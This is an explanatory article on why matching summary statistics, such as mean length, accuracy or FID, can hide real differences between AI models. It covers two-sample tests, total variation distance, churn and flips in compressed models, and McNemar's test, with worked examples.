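# When summary statistics find no difference between two models: how sensitive comparison metrics are

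## Comparing two models by their outputs

Evaluators often judge whether two AI models differ by collecting outputs from each and computing summary statistics, such as average length, word frequencies or benchmark accuracy. When these statistics match, the models may be alike, or the comparison may be too insensitive to detect how they differ.

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a reference model, which serves as the standard, with a candidate model, perhaps a cheaper version of it. She samples 200 answers from each on the same prompts. The answers average 212 words for one model and 215 for the other. Each model's answers use about 3,100 distinct words, and a sentiment scorer rates both sets as mildly positive. None of the differences is statistically significant, so she reports that the two models behave alike.

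She has learned only that three numbers came out close across 200 answers to the prompts she happened to choose. The candidate might get drug dosages wrong or refuse a whole class of questions without changing any of the three numbers much. The models might also be the same, and she can't tell which is true from these results.

### Who relies on such comparisons

An industry benchmark has accepted similar averages as evidence that two versions of a model give the same answers. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf tests of computing performance, lets vendors optimize how they run a standard model, so it has to check that the optimized version still writes what the original wrote. In the v4.0 round, the check for Llama 2 70B used averages. ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, had to stay above 99% or 99.9% of the original's,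 depending on the category. Mean length had to stay within 10% of 294.45 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 265 to 324. With 24,576 questions in the set, sampling noise was probably not the problem. But a vendor could have changed many individual answers and still passed, as long as the averages stayed within these limits.

Comparing an updated model with a reference model can help determine whether a laboratory may skip independent external evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, allows this if the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of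 capability, "within a negligible margin of error". The code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement error but gives no numerical threshold for "negligible".

Users of an API (the interface through which software sends prompts to a model on someone else's machines) usually can't see what is running behind it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave detectably different outputs from the weights Meta had released. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and traced 17 of these services to 187 academic papers. It also audited 24 endpoints directly, and 45.83% of them failed an identity check. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about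 37% through the resellers. Almost any metric would catch a gap that size, but detection is harder when a substitute matches the original model's usual scores.

Auditors also compare compressed or fine-tuned models with their originals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a predeclared limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

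### What "behave alike" can mean

A language model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats. Run the same prompt twice and the answers will often differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore define the output distribution: the probability of each possible output *y* for a given prompt *x*. It also depends on the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. The probability of a whole answer of *L* tokens is a product:

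p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

A model's full output distribution is too large to write out. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^1277 possible strings of 250 tokens. Evaluators therefore have to work from a sample of outputs.

"The models behave alike" can mean at least three things. The strictest meaning is that their output distributions are identical for every prompt that matters. A looser meaning is that the distributions are close by some measure of distance. It can also mean only that the models perform equally well on a task, in which case they can still differ greatly in other ways.

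A common measure of distance is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" and "no". The reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the candidate 60%. The formula is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × (|0.7 − 0.6| + |0.3 − 0.4|) = 0.1

The scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At a value of 0.1, someone who sees a single answer from one of the two models, chosen by coin toss, can guess which model wrote it with at most 55% accuracy, against 50% for blind guessing. The best strategy is to guess the reference on "yes" and the candidate on "no".

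"The answer is correct" is also an event, so two models' accuracies on a prompt can differ by at most the total variation distance between their output distributions. But a small difference in accuracy does not imply a small distance. Suppose option A is the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The reference model picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the candidate picks A 70% and C 30%. Their accuracies are equal, but their distance is 0.3. If B is a harmless mistake and C is a dangerous one, the candidate is less safe on this question despite being equally accurate.

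In practice, too, two models can match in one of these senses and differ in another. *SemanticFold* (2026), a study of a method for compressing the sequence that a language model processes internally, compared Qwen3-8B with and without this compression on 50 prompts. Both versions produced normal-looking text throughout, but they agreed on the first token for 31 prompts and on the whole continuation for only 9. The study concludes that the likelihood of fixed text, the closeness of output distributions and task accuracy measure different things, and that a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. This is consistent with the bound on accuracy above, which requires the true distance on the task's own prompts. Evaluators rarely have that distance.

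### How a two-sample test works

Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat, so an evaluator needs a way to decide when a gap is more than luck. A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding from two samples whether they came from different distributions. She begins by assuming that they came from the same one, an assumption that statisticians call the null hypothesis. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the rest in four steps:

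1. Choose a significance level, by convention usually 0.05.
2. Reduce the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which should be large when the distributions differ.
3. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level.

A p-value of 0.6 means that two samples from the same distribution would show a gap at least as large as the observed one 60% of the time, not that there is a 60% chance the models are alike.

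To get the p-value, the evaluator has to know how the statistic behaves when there is no difference. A permutation test estimates this from the data already collected. If both sets of answers came from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "candidate" are arbitrary, and swapping them should make no systematic difference, a property called exchangeability. So she repeatedly shuffles the labels and recomputes the statistic to see how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the one she observed.

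Suppose three answers from the reference model are 10, 12 and 14 words long, and three from the candidate are 20, 22 and 24, so the means differ by 10. There are 20 ways to split six answers into two labelled groups of three. Only two give a gap of 10 or more in either direction, which are the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above 0.05 even though every candidate answer was longer than every reference answer. With three answers from each model, this test cannot reach significance however different the models are.

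Realistic samples have far too many splits to list, so the evaluator draws random shuffles. If *B* is the number of shuffles and *c* is the number that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, Rauba and colleagues compute the p-value as (1 + c) / (1 + B). Shuffling works with almost any statistic, but it doesn't make up for a poorly chosen one. Their own test compares answers by how similar they are in meaning. They point out that a failure to reject means only that the test detected no shift in that similarity score, and the full distributions of text may still differ.

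A test can produce a false positive, by finding a difference that doesn't exist, or a false negative, by missing one that does. The significance level caps the false positive rate. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated kind and size, and a later section shows how to calculate it. The same test can have excellent power against a change in average length and almost none against a change in which facts the model gets wrong. Choosing a significance level of 0.05 guarantees nothing about power. A procedure that ignored the data and reported a difference at random 5% of the time would meet that level, but its power would also be only 5%.

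### Five explanations of a null result

A null result is a comparison that finds no statistically significant difference. In medicine, the standard warning against treating a null result as proof of no difference is a one-page note in the BMJ, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995). It describes a trial of two treatments for a kind of internal bleeding. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it was real, no better than the procedure that ignores the data. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Nine years later, in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence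 of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) pointed to papers in the BMJ that made the same mistake.

Some tools for comparing models now define a finding of no difference cautiously. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for API resellers that returns either "SAME" or "DIFFERENT". "SAME" means only that the audit found too few mismatches to exceed a bound, which users set by measuring how often the reference model disagrees with itself. In a field study, the audit flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, which does not certify that the other 21 were genuine.

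So when a comparison of two models finds nothing, there are five explanations to consider.

1. The models are alike, at least in the respect that the evaluator measured. This is what everyone hopes for, and showing it takes a different kind of test, an equivalence test with a margin declared in advance.

2. The statistic is blind to the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab drew samples from a normal bell curve and from a distribution with heavier tails, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. A classical test that compares average ranks did worst of all the tests they tried, because the average ranks of the two distributions coincide. More data would not have helped it. Other tests told the same samples apart. A pass mark has the same weakness when it is the only thing an evaluator looks at: as Gao and colleagues note, a measure that records only whether each answer passes an automated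 check can show zero distance between distributions that differ.

3. Opposite differences cancelled when the evaluator pooled the items. If the candidate writes 20 words more on coding prompts and 20 fewer on an equal number of history prompts, the overall mean does not move. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its baseline on a benchmark. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those 145 the models still got different items right. Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found a similar pattern in measures of social bias, where a stable overall score could conceal large and opposing shifts between demographic groups.

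4. The sample was too small. This bites hardest with rare behaviour. If the candidate does something harmful in one answer out of 500, then 200 answers will contain no example at all about two times in three.

5. The prompts did not bring the difference out. Fang and colleagues asked four models for numerical facts of varying obscurity. On common facts, other models matched the reference model's recorded answer between 78% and 96% of the time, which makes it hard to tell who is answering. On facts near the edge of what the reference model knew, the match fell to between 44% and 79%, while the reference model still reproduced its own answers 84% to 93% of the time. The models were the same ones throughout, and only the questions had changed.

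Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they need different remedies. The evaluator with her 200 answers could collect 10,000 from each model on the same prompts, but that would address only the fourth explanation. If the models differ in a way that length, vocabulary and sentiment don't capture, she would still find no difference, with narrower error bars and probably more confidence in the result.

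## What a summary statistic leaves out

More answers do not help if the difference between two models leaves the chosen statistic unchanged. Suppose model A writes answers of either 200 or 400 tokens, each with probability 1/2. Model B writes 300 tokens with probability 3/4, and 100 or 500 tokens with probability 1/8 each. Both average 300 tokens. Their standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the mean, are also equal:

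Model A: √(½ × 100² + ½ × 100²) = 100

Model B: √(¾ × 0² + ⅛ × 200² + ⅛ × 200²) = 100

The two models' answer lengths have the same mean, 300 tokens, and the same standard deviation, 100 tokens, but the models never write answers of the same length. The total variation distance between their length distributions is 1, the maximum, so the length of a single answer is enough to tell which model wrote it. An evaluator who compares only means and standard deviations will find no difference, whether she has 200 answers or two million, because her estimates for both models converge to the same values. Users might well notice a difference, for example if an application cuts answers off at 450 tokens, which would truncate one in eight of model B's answers and none of model A's.

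She could add skewness, which measures whether a distribution leans to one side, but it is zero for both A and B because both are symmetric about 300. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 100 million for A and 400 million for B, so it does distinguish them. But other pairs of different distributions have the same average fourth power too.

Word counts have the same problem. "The drug is safe, not dangerous" and "The drug is dangerous, not safe" contain the same six words, so counting words can't distinguish them. Counting adjacent pairs of words can, but it can't distinguish "Take the red pill, then take the blue pill, then take the green pill" from the same instruction with red and blue swapped. Those two contain the same words, pairs and runs of three, and differ only in runs of four or more words.

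### Counting the blind spots

Mean length, accuracy and the frequency of a word are all averages of a feature, meaning a function that gives each output a number. For accuracy, the number is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose there are *N* possible outputs and the evaluator records *k* average features, f₁ to f_k. Write d₁ to d_N for the differences between the candidate's and the reference model's probabilities for each output. The two models match on every feature when

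d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N = 0

f_j(1) d₁ + f_j(2) d₂ + … + f_j(N) d_N = 0, for each feature j from 1 to k

The first equation holds for any two models, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. There are *k* + 1 linear equations in *N* unknowns, so at least *N* − 1 − *k* independent directions of difference satisfy all of them. If the reference model gives every output a positive probability, the candidate can differ from it slightly in any of these directions without any probability becoming negative.

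The multiple-choice question in the previous section has three possible outputs, a right answer A, a harmless mistake B and a dangerous mistake C. Measuring only one feature, accuracy, leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 invisible direction, which is moving probability from B to C. For a single next token from Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, measuring the averages of a hundred features leaves at least 128,256 − 1 − 100 = 128,155 invisible directions.

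The count also covers the standard deviation, which is not an average but can be computed from the averages of length and squared length. The result extends beyond averages too. A distribution over *N* outputs has *N* − 1 free numbers, and any continuous rule that reduces them to fewer numbers gives some different distributions the same value. A contrived rule could avoid this by interleaving the digits of all the probabilities into one number, but that number would jump after tiny changes in the probabilities, and no realistic sample could estimate it.

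### Distances as the largest gap in an average

Instead of fixing a few features, an evaluator can choose a whole family of functions, *F*, and look for the one whose average differs most between the models:

D(P, Q) = the largest value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|, over all f in F

The distance is zero exactly when every function in the family has the same average under both models, so the choice of family determines which differences the distance misses. If the family contains only length, the distance is the gap in mean length. If it contains every yes-or-no question about an output, the distance is total variation. The Wasserstein distance is between these two, and its family contains every function that changes by at most 1 when the length changes by one token. It equals the average number of tokens by which outputs would have to grow or shrink to turn one model's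 length distribution into the other's.

The table shows these distances between models A and B, and between model A and a copy of it that adds one token to every answer.

| Family of functions | Distance | A and B | A and its longer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Gap in mean length | 0 | 1 token |
| Functions that change by at most 1 per token | Wasserstein | 100 tokens | 1 token |
| All yes-or-no questions | Total variation | 1 | 1 |

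Total variation detects any difference, but it gives an extra token the same weight as the much larger difference between A and B. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) makes the general point that total variation does not depend on how far probability has to move.

Larger families of questions also need more data. If every long answer in two samples is unique, the question "is this one of the answers in the reference sample?" separates the samples perfectly, even when both came from the same model. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with a test that counts exact matches between answers. In theory the test can detect any difference, but small samples may contain no matches. A cruder comparison, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token, worked better on small samples even though it can't detect some differences. Both are forms of maximum mean discrepancy,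 which uses a similarity measure to define the family of questions.

Evaluators have many such distances to choose from. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 methods, excluding those that compare only one property of the data, such as the mean.

### Demonstrations from other fields

The statistician Francis Anscombe published the best-known example of different datasets with matching summary statistics in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (1973). He made up four datasets, each with eleven pairs of values *x* and *y*. In all four, *x* averages 9, *y* averages 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. When plotted, one set shows an ordinary noisy trend, another a smooth curve, and a third a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, every point but one has the same value of *x*, so that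 single point determines the slope.

In *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2017), Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice presented a procedure for making datasets that look different but share the same summary statistics. They started with 142 points that form a dinosaur, drawn by the designer Alberto Cairo. Their program moved randomly chosen points slightly towards a target shape, such as a star or a circle, and rejected any move that changed the means, standard deviations or correlation at the second decimal place. This produced twelve more plots that look nothing like a dinosaur, and the collection became known as the Datasaurus Dozen. In all thirteen plots, the means are 54.26 and 47.83, the standard deviations are 16.76 and 26.93, and the correlation is −0.06. The points have 284 coordinates and only five statistics constrain them, which helps explain why the program could reach almost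 any shape.

A summary statistic can miss differences that people easily notice. Béla Julesz, who studied vision, conjectured in 1962 that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if the textures have the same second-order statistics, which record how often two points a given distance and direction apart have a given pair of shades. He and his colleagues later found counterexamples. In one from 1978, they compared a grid of random black and white squares with a grid built by a rule. In the second grid, coin flips determine the colours of the top row and the left column, and the rest is filled in so that every two-by-two block contains an even number of black squares. Any three squares in this grid behave like independent coin flips, so it matches the random grid even in its third-order statistics. But each row is either a copy of the top row or its negative, and people easily see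 the resulting blocks.

A model's text can also match human language in its word frequencies and still be gibberish. Word frequencies in human languages roughly follow Zipf's law: the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that random typing produces nearly the same pattern. If a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar, all equally often, the probability of any particular word of *L* letters is proportional to 1/27^L. There are 26^L such words, so a word's rank in the frequency table grows roughly as 26^L. Frequency therefore falls as rank to the power −(ln 27 / ln 26), or about −1.01, compared with −1 for Zipf's law. However, Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Brita Elvevåg found in 2010 that more careful tests of word ranks could distinguish random typing from real English texts.

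### The Fréchet Inception Distance

In machine learning, the best-documented case is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, the standard score for image generators. An evaluator runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and takes 2,048 features of each image from a late layer. For each set, she calculates the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. FID is the squared Wasserstein distance (in a version that averages squared distances) between two bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distributions with those means and covariances:

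FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. A lower score is better, and models A and B from the start of this section would get a perfect 0 on length. The full FID uses about 2.1 million averages and still misses any difference that leaves those averages unchanged.

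*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof that, under any measure based only on means and covariances, every distribution that varies at all is at distance zero from some different distribution. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, an example is a set of independent coin flips, one for each independent direction of variation, that land exactly one standard deviation above or below the mean. For a bell curve with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, the coin flip gives 200 or 400, which is model A.

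To show the effect on real pixels, Chen started with 512 images of noise and adjusted them until their feature means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they got a better FID (24.7) than a fresh set of real photographs (58.6). The real photographs didn't score zero because FID runs high in small samples. Chen deliberately tuned the noise to the same photographs used for scoring, so the result shows that FID can rate noise above real photographs, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary generators get good scores this way.

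Chen also tested whether more data would help, by comparing features of real images with an artificial two-cluster distribution that had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples on each side, FID was 24.5 for this comparison and 24.3 for real images against other real images. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. A test combining several similarity measures detected the difference in all 20 trials with 2,000 samples.

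More data can fix some FID errors. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives an example in which FID ranked two artificial distributions in the wrong order in all 100 trials with 50,000 samples, but in the right order every time with 100,000. The true FID values differed, and the error came from bias at the smaller sample size. When two models have the same true FID, the metric can't distinguish them at any sample size.

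In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) split a two-dimensional Gaussian into four clusters and moved them apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances, stayed at 0.0, even with a correction for sample size, while maximum mean discrepancy rose from 0 to 244.9 on their scale. They also asked people to compare images from a full image generator with images from the same generator stopped early. Raters preferred the full version 92.5% to 6.9%, but the early-stopped version had the lower, and so better, FID (18.42 against 21.40). Comparing only means and covariances may not explain this second result, because Kernel Inception Distance, which also compares third-order averages of the same Inception features, ranked the early-stopped version higher too. The features themselves may be partly responsible.

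FID can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that refines each picture in steps. Using more steps raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, an automated measure of quality, but worsened their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. One direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, accounted for 24% of the distance and about two-thirds of the increase. With more steps, the pictures drifted further towards simple compositions, which made them less like COCO but not worse. Lee and Kim warn that engineers often accept a faster sampling method if its FID is no worse than the original's, even though individual images may be worse.

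Other recent work disagrees about how far to trust FID. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) notes that researchers designed it for training an earlier kind of generator and put speed ahead of statistical rigour. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical AI, considers the Gaussian approximation reasonable for natural images and recommends FID for comparing models. Yet Jayasumana and colleagues had already run three normality tests on the features of 30,000 COCO images, and all three decisively rejected normality. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that FID is still the most common metric in medical image synthesis, even though its features come from a network trained on everyday images. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) advises treating FID as a practical measure of image quality, which is hard to reconcile with Lee and Kim's results.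 Wu concludes that the criticisms "do not make FID useless" and that its results are most trustworthy when researchers carefully control the features, image processing and sample size. None of these works disputes the blind spot, which *MIND* (2026), a proposal for a replacement, also lists among FID's drawbacks.

### What coarse statistics are good for

Coarse statistics are still worth using, partly because they take almost no compute and are easy to understand. Most people can interpret a 30-word gap in average length but not a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.02. Coarse statistics can also be more sensitive than sophisticated ones to the differences they capture. When Chen removed two of the ten object classes from samples of 200 images, FID detected the change in 93% of trials and Chen's own broader test detected it in 85%. FID depends only on the mean and covariance, and removing whole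 classes shifts both.

A difference in a summary statistic is also good evidence in a way that a match is not. Identical distributions have identical statistics, so if the gap is larger than sampling noise can explain, the models differ. The gap even gives a minimum for how much. If a feature always lies between *a* and *b*, then

total variation distance ≥ |gap in the average| / (b − a)

If no answer can exceed 500 tokens and the true mean lengths differ by 50, the total variation distance is at least 0.1. When the means are equal, the formula gives only a lower bound of 0, which holds for any two models.

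Sometimes the average is all that matters. A company that pays by the token, for example, will spend the same on model A as on model B in the long run. But the evaluator in the previous section wanted to know whether two models "behave alike", and she measured length, vocabulary and sentiment because they were easy to measure. Adding more features at random won't help her much, since each new average covers at most one more of the many directions in which the models can differ. She would do better to decide which differences would matter, such as wrong dosages, and include a statistic that detects each one. She can then test the dosage statistic by planting a few wrong dosages in the answers.

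## Equal scores built from different answers

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about coding and 50 about history. The reference model answers "yes" to every coding question and "no" to every history question. The candidate model does the opposite. Both answer "yes" 50% of the time, but they disagree on all 100 questions.

A more sensitive distance won't help her if she pools the answers first. Each model's pool is half "yes" and half "no", so the total variation distance between the two pools is 0, although it is 1 on every question. The models differ in which questions they answer "yes" to, and pooling discards that information. Accuracy can hide the difference too. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions on each topic, both models score 50%.

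### Net difference and churn

The evaluator can avoid this by marking both models on the same items and counting how often the marks differ. The counts below come from Singh's collection of public comparisons. They compare Baize-v2-7B, a 2023 chat model, with a compressed version of it on 198 high-school geography questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
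|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 51 | 34 (lost) |
| **Original wrong** | 34 (gained) | 79 |

Each model got 85 questions right, or 42.9%. With *N* items in total, two quantities describe the change:

net difference = (gained − lost) / N = (34 − 34) / 198 = 0

churn = (gained + lost) / N = (34 + 34) / 198 = 34.3%

The net difference is the gap between two models' accuracies. Churn is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It is never smaller than the net difference, but it can be much larger. Two models that both score 50% can have any churn from 0 to 100%. Two models that both score 95% can differ on at most 10% of items, because each gets only 5% wrong. Equal scores therefore allow less disagreement on an easy benchmark than on a hard one.

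### Why McNemar's test can return p = 1

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard test for a net difference on shared items. It ignores items on which both models got the same mark, since these add equally to both scores. If neither model is more accurate, each remaining item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin flip. The exact p-value is the probability that this many coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the observed gains and losses.

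In the geography example, 68 items changed and they split 34 to 34. Every possible split is at least that uneven, so the p-value is 1. If the compressed model had lost 44 items and gained 24, the p-value would have been about 0.02. McNemar's original version uses an approximation based on the statistic

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

which is 0 for the observed split and 5.9 for the uneven one.

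A p-value of 1 is correct here, because the test checks only whether one model is more accurate than the other. It would also be 1 if the compressed model had lost one item and gained one. This p-value does not establish that the two models are equally accurate on geography questions in general. When the net difference is near zero, its standard error is roughly √(churn / N), which is 4.2 percentage points here, so the data are compatible with a true difference of about 8 points in either direction.

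McNemar's test is still much better than treating the two scores as unrelated samples. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that with accuracy near 50% and churn near 10%, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, they detected a drop of 0.79 points in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some intermediate results at lower precision (p = 0.00002). Churn alone doesn't show whether a model got worse, since another compressed version had almost the same churn (8.7% against 9.0%) but no loss of accuracy.

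### Flips in compressed models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, drew attention to churn in compressed models and called the changed items "flips". They tested six ways of quantizing a model, or storing its numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. When they removed layers from Llama 2 13B, flips rose almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy changed little.

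Compression fixes about as many answers as it breaks, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the model prefers its top option. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap in probability between the best and second-best options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small errors from compression change wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

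At those rates, a model that originally scored 60% on a test would lose 3.0 points by changing right answers to wrong ones. It would also change its wrong answers on 5.3% of the items, and if a third of those changes landed on the right option, it would gain 1.8 points. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is usually above a third because the other options aren't equally likely, which brings gains and losses closer together. So we should expect accuracy to stay nearly the same after compression, even when many answers have changed.

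Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting these would have raised the number of changed answers by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, and by 43% on MMLU. Whether these changes matter depends on what the wrong answers are, as with the harmless and dangerous mistakes in the earlier multiple-choice example. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of items that both models get right. If the two accuracies are known, this share can be calculated from churn and vice versa, so it also misses changes between wrong answers.

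Dutta and colleagues also recommend reporting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token *t*:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over t of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence measures how far the candidate model's distribution, Q, is from the reference model's, P. If the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and the candidate with probability 0.6, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so differences on separate questions can't cancel when the evaluator averages them. On MMLU, ranking compressed models by KL divergence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by flips (a rank correlation of 0.98). Flips are easier to compute because they need only answers marked right or wrong, while KL divergence needs the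 models' token probabilities.

Perplexity, a common score for how well a model predicts a fixed text, has the same weakness as accuracy. It depends on the average log-probability of the tokens, so a compressed model can give some tokens a lower probability than the original does and others a higher one, yet have the same score.

Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with free-form answers, to test whether flips matter to users when accuracy is unchanged. GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. The original Llama 2 70B chat model scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the answers of an 8-bit and a 4-bit version whose MMLU accuracy was within 1 point of the original's. The 4-bit version often failed to follow instructions. When asked for only books published after 1980, for example, it included some from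 1954.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The researchers picked the examples and call their reading of them subjective. One compressed version of Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points above its original, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could also account for much of the 70B model's losses. All six compressed 70B versions scored below the original, but they were all compared with the same original score, so if that score was high by chance, all six would look worse. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, and they accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark.

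### How common the cancellation is

Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, median churn was 12.0% and the median net difference was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio within a typical comparison was lower, at 3.9, excluding the 145 comparisons where the net difference was zero and the ratio is undefined. Most of those still had some churn, and median churn across all 145 was 7.2%.

Of the comparisons, 1,398 use an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, to which volunteers submitted compressed versions of models from 2023. The other 309 use a vendor's own tests of compressed Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Newer compression changes fewer answers, with median churn falling from 13.7% in the older group to 4.8% in the newer one. The median net difference also fell, from 2.6 points to 0.9, so it still understates the change by a factor of about 5.2.

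The ratio depends on how many items a benchmark has. If 12% of items change and gains and losses are equally likely, the typical net difference from chance alone is about 1.7 points on 200 items and 0.7 points on 1,000, which gives ratios of about 7 and 16. Exact ties are also common on small tests. With 68 changed items, as in the geography example, gains and losses would match exactly about one time in ten. Singh chose that example because it was the most extreme tie in the collection. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,311 come from MMLU, mostly from tests of single subjects.

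The results also call for caution because the paper is a preprint by a single author. The collection is observational and covers only what people chose to submit or publish, so it can't show how compression affects models in general. Singh corrected the collection after seeing the results, when a check found that the software had left out eligible comparisons. The correction raised the total from 1,155 to 1,707. In 36 excluded cases, the leaderboard scores of the original and compressed models came from entirely different questions.

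Singh also ran a controlled experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for compressing a model to 4 bits. Both use a small sample of text, the calibration sample, to decide how to round the model's numbers. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five calibration samples from the same collection of web text and giving both methods the same sample each time. Singh then tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for a total of eight combinations of model and test.

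For Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, average accuracy was 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, a net difference of 0.58 points. But the model answered 9.12% of problems correctly only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ, so churn was 17.66%, about 30 times the net difference. This was the largest ratio among the eight comparisons, and the median was 12.7. Two compressed versions of a model can be closer to each other in accuracy than either is to the original, so the net difference between them can understate churn even more.

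In five of the eight combinations, changing only the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher. Three of these reversals were on GSM8K, where 1,000 items are too few to measure gaps this small reliably. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ led by 2.2 points with one sample and trailed by 2.3 with another, but the standard error of each gap was about 1.3 points. The MMLU evidence is stronger because the test has 14,042 questions. AWQ beat GPTQ by 2.9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B with one calibration sample and lost by 1.2 with another. The standard error was only about 0.4, so an engineer who ran the comparison once could easily have picked the wrong method.

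### How much a model disagrees with itself

Some churn appears even when the model has not changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 items with the same command and the temperature at zero, which should remove all randomness, and 1.3% of the marks changed. Using different software or hardware changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of operations slightly affects the result, sometimes enough to make the model choose another token. Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for overlooking this.

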